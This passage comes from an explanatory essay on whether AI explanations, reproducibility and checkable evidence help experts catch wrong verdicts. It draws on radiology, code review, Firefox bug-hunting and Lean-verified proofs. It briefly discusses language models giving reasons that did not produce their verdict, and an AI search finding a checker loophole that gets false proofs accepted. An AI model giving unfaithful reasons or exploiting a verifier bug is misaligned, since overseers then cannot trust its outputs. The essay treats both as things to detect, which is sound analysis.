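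The bone-age radiologists had much less evidence to check the tool against. They compared a single X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one reference image for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, which no textbook image could confirm, so they looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds. An explanation might have helped here. Two of the radiologists wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, and one said that, if so, they might disagree with its result. Software that highlights the parts of the X-ray that influence the result already existed, but the hospital had not installed it.

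The breast radiologists' behavior is harder to explain. Their tool marked exact places on the mammogram, and they could zoom in and compare earlier images. But each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient, and they often dismissed the tool's marks on tissue they had already judged normal. They worried most about whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark on the image did little to settle that. The lung radiologists worried more about overlooking a nodule, so a circle around a possible one was what they needed.

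Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' use of the tools depended on time pressure, the other evidence available, and whether the tool reduced their uncertainty. The departments differed in all three, so the study cannot separate their effects. The lung radiologists made more use of their tool, but the researchers lacked full information on what later happened to patients, so it is not certain that the tool improved their diagnoses.

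*Critical Engagement* (2025), an article on the ethics of medical AI, argues that designers should let practitioners understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with it critically. The lung radiologists lacked that understanding but still engaged critically, because they knew where to look and had their own evidence to consult there.

### Location, local knowledge and a next step

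The reasons experts found useful mostly located the problem, made sense for the particular patient or project, and suggested a next step, such as applying replacement code, looking more closely at part of a scan or examining the patient. A precise location was not enough for the breast radiologists, and core developers rejected many comments on specific lines because the tool had no information about what the code was for.

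Zhong's comparison of AI and human code reviewers suggests that knowledge of the project makes a large difference to whether developers adopt a suggestion. All the comments referred to specific blocks of code. On code written by people, 88% of the AI reviewers' comments identified a weakness and proposed an improvement without asking a question, compared with 31% of the human reviewers' comments. Yet developers adopted 56.5% of the human reviewers' code suggestions, more than three times the rate for AI. They most often adopted suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class or a local convention. They adopted 76% of these, but AI reviewers rarely made them.

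Human reviewers had other advantages. They suggested code in only 21% of their discussions, while AI reviewers did so in 57%, so the humans may have made suggestions only when they were confident. A developer may also find it harder to ignore a colleague, particularly one whose approval she needs.

Among the unadopted AI suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that the code was incorrect or would have broken the program (28.7% of cases). Each of those suggestions had come with an exact location and a ready-to-apply fix.

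## Do explanations help experts catch wrong verdicts?

An explanation can help an expert catch a wrong verdict by exposing a bad reason for it. If a tool reports lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the radiologist knows that something has gone wrong before she looks for a tumour. But an explanation can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive. If the tool highlights a harmless scar inside the lung, the reason resembles one she might have given herself, and she may accept a verdict that she would have questioned without the explanation.

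### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

Both effects can occur at once, and a single overall figure can hide the harmful one. Suppose an expert answers yes or no in 100 cases, and a tool gives her the right answer in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, she is always correct when she rejects a wrong verdict.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
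| Wrong verdicts followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 20 points |
| Agreement with the tool | 68% | 86% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 78% |

With explanations, the expert makes six more correct decisions but catches only 6 of the tool's 20 wrong verdicts, compared with 12 without them. Her accuracy rises mainly because she follows the tool more often and the tool is usually right. If she always followed it, she would be correct in 80 cases, more than she manages with or without explanations.

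The gap has to shrink somewhat as she follows more verdicts, since an expert who follows all of them has no gap. A fairer comparison is with an expert who gets no explanations but follows 18 more verdicts, picked at random from the 32 she would have rejected. She would be correct 76.5 times on average, so three-quarters of the improvement takes no skill in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

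If *t* is the share of verdicts that are right, *r* the share of right verdicts that she follows and *w* the share of wrong ones that she follows, then:

accuracy = *tr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *w*)

In the example, explanations raise *r* by 15 points and *w* by 30, which improves accuracy only if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it were right half the time, the same changes would lower her accuracy from 67.5% to 60%.

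Researchers need both accuracy and agreement to work out how many wrong verdicts people followed. In a yes-or-no task, that number is half of (agreement − accuracy + wrong verdicts), which here is half of (86 − 78 + 20), or 14. Researchers who reported only accuracy would call these explanations a success, and agreement alone would not show whether the extra agreement was good.

### Clinicians and biased models

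In 2022 and early 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

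The clinicians also saw ratings from a reasonably accurate AI model for some patients and from a biased one for others. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed.

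| | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. That difference could easily be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. These heat maps should have made the bias unusually easy to spot, because those for the model that relied on age highlighted features such as bone density, while the clinicians were looking for heart and lung disease. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

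Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees collarbones highlighted in colour on an X-ray has to know that the colours show what influenced the model, and then infer that it was influenced by something irrelevant.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found similar problems among data scientists. The researchers observed 11 of them using two interpretability tools, SHAP and one that builds models simple enough for the user to see the effect of each factor separately, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists tended to over-trust the tools and often misread their output. They were looking for faults in a whole model rather than diagnosing one patient, but the result makes it doubtful that technical training alone would have protected Jabbour's clinicians.

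### Two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays

Another experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians. The researchers counted the 132 radiologists as experts and the 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine as non-experts, although three-quarters of all participants were still residents. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays from Gaube's earlier study with the help of a supposed AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two.

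Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw the X-ray next to a typical image of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system.

| Share of diagnoses that were correct | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

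Only the difference in the first row is statistically reliable. Physicians also accepted the advice more quickly when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. Over the full mix of cases, they did about 5 points better with boxes than with comparison images, even though the boxes didn't help them catch errors. The study included relatively few cases with wrong advice, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm in those cases. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than a verdict alone.

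When the advice was correct, boxes had an advantage for radiologists if the system reported low confidence, and for the other physicians if it reported high confidence. But the physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ reliably between the two kinds of explanation, so a survey would probably have missed the effect on their diagnoses.

### Over-reliance in people with less training

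Experiments with untrained people are easier to run at large scale and show the persuasive effect more clearly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, although many failed the screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI, a language model of that period, was about as accurate as an unaided person.

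On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88%, which was not reliably different. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

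On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation did 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations may be less dangerous for experts who can spot the error themselves.

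Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped. But doubting an answer helps only if the person can then find the right one, and overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, designed explanations to expose errors. In 2022 they asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, with the help of a supposed algorithm. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how each of five qualifications had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were too low as well, and anyone who compared the chart with the CV could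 have seen the mistake. For example, the chart showed one applicant's above-average final grade counting heavily against them.

Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not, but the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. The charts also made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, by about half a point on a five-point scale. About 40% of participants said they had experience selecting applicants, and adjusting for this did not change the results. However, any experience of selecting applicants is a loose definition of expertise, and a seasoned recruiter might have done better.

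*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In March 2025, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP charts of the factors behind the AI's verdicts. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

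Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to be misled once the analysis allowed for their other attitudes. But they also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes were misled more often.

However, the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They surveyed participants' attitudes after the task, when those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The correlation between receiving explanations and being misled was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

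### Studies in which accuracy rose

Explanations have improved experts' accuracy in some studies. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two.

Similar studies have found different effects of explanations on accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), 116 clinicians were no more accurate with explanations than with an AI system's verdicts alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with verdicts alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists improved,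 while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's verdicts, and 88.5% with both verdicts and explanations. The 0.8-point gain from adding explanations could be due to chance.

An overall gain as large as the dermatologists' could come entirely from following a good tool more often, which produced most of the gain in the worked example. Such a gain is good for patients either way, but it does not show that the dermatologists caught more of the tool's errors. The review of 13 studies gives a more direct hint that explanations can expose errors. It cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it.

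### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why the results vary so much. It argues that explanations lead to *complementary performance*, in which a person and a tool together do better than either would alone, only when they make the tool's verdict easier to verify. Explaining how the tool reached its verdict is usually not enough.

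Their main example is a tool that says there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze herself. If the tool draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that take a very long time to find but are quick to check. However, a failed check may not show that the verdict is wrong. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but there may still be another way through.

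Even a poor tool is useful to an expert who can check every answer perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine a tool that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. She accepts the tool's answer when she can see that it is right and solves the other 90% of cases herself. She gets half of those right, which brings her overall accuracy to 55%. In the earlier example, the expert had a much better tool but could not match its accuracy.

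Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they allow this kind of check. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why showing a tool's reasoning seldom exposes its errors. The tool can be wrong for a reason that seems sensible, as with the highlighted praise. It can also be right for a bad reason, and an expert who rejects the reason may then wrongly reject the verdict too. If she rejects only the reason, she still has to solve the problem herself, so the tool has saved her no time.

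Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier studies, most of them on tasks like predicting income or spotting fake reviews. In 24, the explanations did not let people verify the tool's answer, and Fok and Weld could not credit the explanations in any of these with complementary performance, where the person and tool together do better than either alone. In the other five, the explanations did allow verification, and the person and tool achieved complementary performance.

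The split is suspiciously neat, given that Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Bansal's paper, which Weld co-wrote, also appears to list one of the five successes, a study on trivia questions, among studies without complementary performance. A stronger test would have independent judges rate, before anyone sees the results, how easy each explanation is to check.

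The theory fits Jabbour's trial well. A heat map that highlights the bones discredits the model's reasoning, but it does not show whether the patient has pneumonia. An 82-year-old with respiratory failure may well have it, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis herself.

It also explains part of the chest X-ray experiment. A box around a real abnormality shows a physician where to look, so she can confirm a correct finding faster. If the box is in the wrong place, she can dismiss what is inside it and still not know what is wrong elsewhere in the image. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports a similar limit in cancer staging, where doctors combine findings from a scan to judge how far the disease has spread. One type of explanation helped radiologists check individual lesions and find errors there, but gave them too little information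 on how the AI had reached the overall stage.

Hunsicker's experiment is harder to fit with Fok and Weld's account. Participants could have checked the bar for an applicant's final grade against the CV in seconds, but the charts still drew them towards the wrong scores. Perhaps few of them checked. Or perhaps they saw that the grade was wrong but didn't know what the total should have been, so they stayed near the only number they had. Fok and Weld accept that people's willingness to engage with an explanation also matters. The presence of an explanation may itself make checking seem unnecessary.

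The dermatologists' improvement is consistent with the theory, which concerns teams that outperform both the person and the tool. Explanations can still improve people's accuracy when they would otherwise rely too little on a tool that is more accurate than they are. In software, a failing test can help a developer check a reported defect, much as the drawn path helps a person check a maze solution, provided that the developer runs the test.

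### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

Explanations are not always *faithful* to how the tool reached its verdict. SHAP charts are calculated from the model itself, but Matschak and colleagues point out that such methods only approximate a complex model and can be misleading.

The reasons a language model gives for its verdict are even less certain. The model generates them as text, as it does the verdict, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached that verdict. Suppose a developer submits a code change with a comment calling it a quick hack. The model might reject the change because of the comment but give weak error handling as the reason. She could test this by deleting only the comment and asking again. If the model then accepts the change, weak error handling was probably not why it rejected the first version.

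In the code reviewer that Gao and colleagues built, the model wrote its detailed notes after making its recommendation, so the notes cannot have produced the recommendation, though they may still be true of the code. Hunsicker and colleagues warn that current language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, which makes it harder to tell from an explanation whether to follow the verdict.

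Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less than whether the user can verify it. If a model rejects a code change and cites weak error handling, the developer can check the error handling and fix it if it is weak, whatever led the model to reject the change. A full list of a large model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking one verdict.

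Bansal's experiment gives this some support. Participants who saw highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand were about as accurate as those who saw highlights computed from the model, even though the hand-chosen highlights could not have reflected the AI's own process.

Faithfulness matters more when an expert uses the same tool every day and needs to learn where it goes wrong. Jabbour's heat maps highlighted the bones because they reflected what the biased model was using. A language model with the same bias could explain its verdict by citing a hazy area in the left lung. A clinician who checked might well find one, since many patients with respiratory failure have hazy areas on their X-rays. The explanation would not mention age, so she could discover the bias only by comparing the model's verdicts on many older and younger patients.

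## What does it add if a verdict can be reproduced?

A tool is easier to investigate if its verdicts can be reproduced. A developer who suspects that an automated code reviewer rejected her change because of a comment in it can delete the comment and resubmit the change. But she can learn from the new verdict only if the tool would have rejected the unaltered change a second time. Reproducibility also ensures that two people who submit the same code get the same verdict, and that nobody can get a rejected change accepted by submitting it repeatedly.

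Reproducing a verdict doesn't show an expert user whether it is right. She needs evidence she can check to know that, and a tool can provide reproducible verdicts or checkable evidence without providing both.

| | Bare verdict | Verdict with checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict every time** | A fixed rule that flags every division in the code | A program that returns a short proof with each answer |
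| **Verdict varies between runs** | A language model's "reject" | A language model's "reject", with a test that fails whenever anyone runs it |

### Repeated mistakes and varying verdicts

Suppose a rule flags every division because the divisor might be zero. If the line above has already ruled out zero, the warning will be wrong in the same way every time the tool runs. The developer can at least learn this pattern and allow for it. Other repeatable errors are much harder to notice. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives an example from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of LEDA's programs, which tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, had an error that was found only after years of intensive use.

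Language models can give different verdicts on identical input. One main reason is that a model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If "reject" has a probability of 70% and "accept" 30%, the tool will reject the same input on some runs and accept it on others.

Always choosing the most probable word removes this source of variation, but not every source. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In the standard number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two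 almost equally probable words is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

If a change has a 70% chance of rejection, two runs on it would agree only 58% of the time. If the developer resubmitted it until it passed, she would have an 83% chance of success within five attempts. She would also learn little from her experiment with the comment. If deleting the comment lowered the chance of rejection from 70% to 50%, she would see a rejection followed by an acceptance 35% of the time, but she would see the same thing 21% of the time if the comment made no difference. She would have to run both versions many times to find out whether the comment mattered.

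The tool's designers could make it more consistent by running the model several times and reporting the majority verdict. With five runs, the chance of rejection rises from 70% to 84%, and with 25 runs it rises to 98%. If the change is sound, this makes the tool more repeatable but also more often wrong. Reporting the split between the runs could still be useful, since a vote of 13 to 12 suggests a doubtful case, although even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

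### The Firefox bugs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has tried language models both with and without checkable evidence. In its early audits, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read high-risk code and reported possible security flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls these experiments promising but says they produced too many false alarms for large-scale use. Other open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl, were also receiving AI-written reports that looked plausible but were wrong, and refuting such reports took longer than producing them.

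*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for security flaws in early 2026. After 20 minutes, Claude reported that the part of the browser that runs JavaScript could keep using memory it had already released, which might let an attacker overwrite data. One researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then did the same. By the time they had sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix, Claude had found another 50 inputs that crashed Firefox.

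After looking at a few more validated reports, Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without validating each finding first. Its engineers did not need to rely on Anthropic's judgement of each bug because they could run the test cases themselves. The quality of the first few reports may also have reassured them. When Anthropic asked what had made the reports trustworthy, the Firefox team named minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the fault, and candidate fixes.

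The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the work led to 22 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, 14 of them for high-severity bugs, and uncovered 90 other bugs. Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours of the first reports.

A test case can prove that a program fails without showing how much the failure matters. Many of the less serious findings were assertion failures, in which the program stops because one of its internal checks has failed. To find out whether an attacker could use the bugs, Ben Asher and colleagues had Claude try to write working attacks. It succeeded for only two of them in several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's defences removed. Mozilla usually judges how serious a bug is by the symptoms of the crash, not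 by building an attack, and assumes that someone with enough time could exploit certain kinds of memory error.

Mozilla then built its own system on the equipment it already used for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. The system assigns a model to a particular file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run the test, see what happens and try again. The system discards suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce and removes duplicates before engineers assess and fix the rest.

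A model can be told that there is a bug even when there may be none, as long as a program then tests each bug it reports and discards those that do not cause a failure. Without the tests, this instruction would probably lead to false alarms. Only the tests have to behave consistently, so variation between the model's runs is less of a problem. It can even help, because a second run may find a bug that the first one missed.

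Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Some of these bugs had survived for many years. One test case builds a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest row count the browser had space to store, so the count overflows. Years of fuzzing had not found this bug, but an engineer can see the fault by opening the test page.

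The Firefox case is strong evidence that experts will act on AI verdicts they can check, because Mozilla's engineers had been sceptical and then changed hundreds of pieces of code. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the tests, because Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them, which arrived at about the same time. Mozilla also reports how many bugs it fixed but not how many reports its engineers examined and rejected, so no one can calculate the system's precision from these figures.

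Engineers still have to judge whether a test is fair. Firefox runs the contents of web pages in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that limits the damage an attacker can do. When the model looks for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets it alter the browser's own code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. This is fair because an attacker who had already taken over that process could do the same. If the model changed code outside the sandbox, the test might fail just as dramatically, but the failure would not be evidence of a flaw in Firefox.

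### Tests that fail by chance

A failing test is much weaker evidence of a bug if it sometimes fails on correct code. Developers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others. The cause may be a slow network, data left behind by an earlier test, or two operations that do not always finish in the same order.

Even a very low rate of false failures causes trouble when there are many tests. If each of *n* tests fails falsely with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false failure is:

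1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a developer runs 1,000 tests on correct code, and each test fails falsely 0.1% of the time, about 63% of runs will have at least one failure.

The low base rate of defects makes this worse, as it does for other alarms. Suppose developers submit 100 changes, five of which break something and always make a test fail. About 60 of the 95 sound changes will also produce a failure, so only five of the 65 failed runs, or 8%, point to a real defect. Each test is right 99.9% of the time on sound code, but a developer who has learned to dismiss failed runs has correctly noticed that a failed run is weak evidence of a defect.

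Rerunning the failed tests helps a great deal if false failures are independent. In the example, a given test has a one-in-a-million chance of failing falsely twice in a row, so the chance that this happens to any of 1,000 tests is about 0.1%. Almost every failure that remains after one rerun is real. Rerunning helps less if the same problem, such as an overloaded machine, disturbs both runs.

Requiring reproducibility can also hide real defects, because some bugs appear only when two operations happen to collide. If such a bug shows up in one run out of ten, a developer who sees a failure and repeats the test will see it pass 90% of the time, and may well dismiss the failure as flaky. She would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug at least once. A system that discards whatever it cannot reproduce avoids false alarms but will sometimes miss real bugs in the same way.

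A good test case can overcome this problem by making the collision more likely. One of the Firefox tests gives the browser thousands of certificate hashes, short codes that identify security certificates. Copying them takes the browser so long that a second operation has time to interfere. The bug depends on timing and would rarely appear in normal use, but the test lets the engineer trigger it deliberately.

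### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, a program can supply conclusive evidence that its answer is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns, with each answer, a *witness*, which is an easily checked proof that the answer is correct. The LEDA error described above helped to persuade Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher to make such algorithms a principle of the library's design.

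Their simplest example is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The task is to decide whether you can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. A manager faces the same problem if she wants to divide her staff into two teams and keep apart certain pairs who do not get on. Each person is a point, each of those pairs is a line, and the colours are the teams.

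An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the manager has to trust the answer. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, which she can check by going through the list of feuding pairs to confirm that no pair shares a team. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Suppose Ana is feuding with Ben, Ben with Chloe, Chloe with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ana. If Ana is on the red team, then Ben must be green, Chloe red, Dev green and Eve red. But Eve cannot be on the same team as Ana, so no division works, regardless of who else is on the staff.

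The program finds these witnesses with little extra work:

1. It colours any point red, gives that point's neighbours the other colour, and continues outwards, recording which point each new one got its colour from. (If the network has separate parts, it does this for each part.)
2. It then looks at every line. If all of them join points of different colours, it returns the colouring.
3. If a line joins two points of the same colour, it traces both back through the recorded points until the two paths meet. Colours alternate along each path, so the paths have either both an even or both an odd number of lines. Together they have an even number, and the line between the two points makes the total odd.

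The manager does not have to follow any of this, or even know that an odd loop exists whenever a colouring is impossible. She only needs to understand why the loop in front of her rules out a colouring. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checking procedure is not enough if the user cannot see why passing it proves the answer.

Checking the answer against its witness protects the user from errors in both the program and the method it is based on. Programmers can write a much simpler program to do the checking, and they may be able to prove that the checker is correct even if they can't prove this for the original program. If the check fails, the user knows that either the answer or the witness is wrong, but not which.

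McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also proved that any deterministic program can, in principle, return a weak kind of witness if someone has formally proved the program correct. This construction is artificial, though, and for many problems nobody had found a natural witness.

Sometimes one answer is easy to verify but the opposite answer is not. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. In the meantime, researchers had shown that no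 route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so they already knew that Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best.

Software defects show the same asymmetry. A single failing test can prove a verdict that a program has a bug, but a verdict that it has none usually can't be proved, because even a thousand passing tests may miss one. Many medical verdicts can't be proved this way in either direction. No calculation on the pixels of a scan can prove that a growth is malignant, so doctors have to look for evidence elsewhere, for instance by taking a tissue sample.

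### Machine-checked proofs

AI systems now provide their most complete evidence in mathematics. Their developers often publish proofs in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a program can check each logical step. Lean's *kernel*, which does the final check, gives the same verdict on a given proof every time, so the result is repeatable as well as checkable.

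On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products and differ only in the signs of those products. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that shortcuts give the determinant of an *n* × *n* table in a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

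Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as:

2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *k*. Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰⁰, equals 2^(100 log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows 100 log *n* or any other multiple of log *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so a large gap remains. Both companies published Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

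A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can leave checking the proof to a program such as Lean, but she still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement captures what the accompanying paper means.

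Such a mismatch can arise from a small slip. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone defined the determinant as *ad* − *bc* for natural numbers. For a table with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the correct answer is 4 − 6 = −2, but this definition would give 0. Lean could correctly check theorems about this function, but they would not be theorems about the determinant. Readers who discussed an earlier AI proof under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly encoded statement was a more likely fault than a bug in Lean itself.

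But bugs in the checker do occur. The July 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) describe a fault that let a maliciously written program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. An independent checker called nanoda did not share this fault but had recently had another, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the fault in Lean, showed that one proof could exploit both. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof passed Lean's check only because of the bug. The team issued a fix an hour after receiving a formal report.

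The security firm Trail of Bits made a similar point with a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A Lean command that lists the proof's assumptions shows one that should make a careful reader suspicious, because it means she must also trust Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept could conceivably find such a loophole, which is a good reason to use several checkers and look at the list of assumptions.

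Experts already act on these checks before they understand the proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof of a quantum computing theorem that he had wanted to prove since 2016, when he proved a weaker version. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning interesting but opaque, yet he presumed the proof was correct because there was said to be a Lean version. He expected to need some time to digest it. According to Computational Complexity, in September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, announced three results with Lean-verified proofs but held back a fourth because the verification had not finished.

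These are a few specialists in a field where checking can be nearly perfect, and they had other reasons for confidence. Yuen could see that the proof started from his own work. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson accepted another AI proof without fully understanding it, but leading researchers had also explained the result.

Explanations are still needed when a proof has a certificate. Fortnow wanted to know whether the proof of VP ≠ VNP helps settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. To answer this, he had to look at how the proof works. It splits the problem into two cases and uses a different technique for each. He concluded that neither technique would cope with the full power of ordinary computation, and that P versus NP therefore remains far out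 of reach. According to Root.cz, after a series of further AI results that week, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Both accept the theorem, but a proof checker cannot determine which of them is right about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is.

### What reviewers say they require

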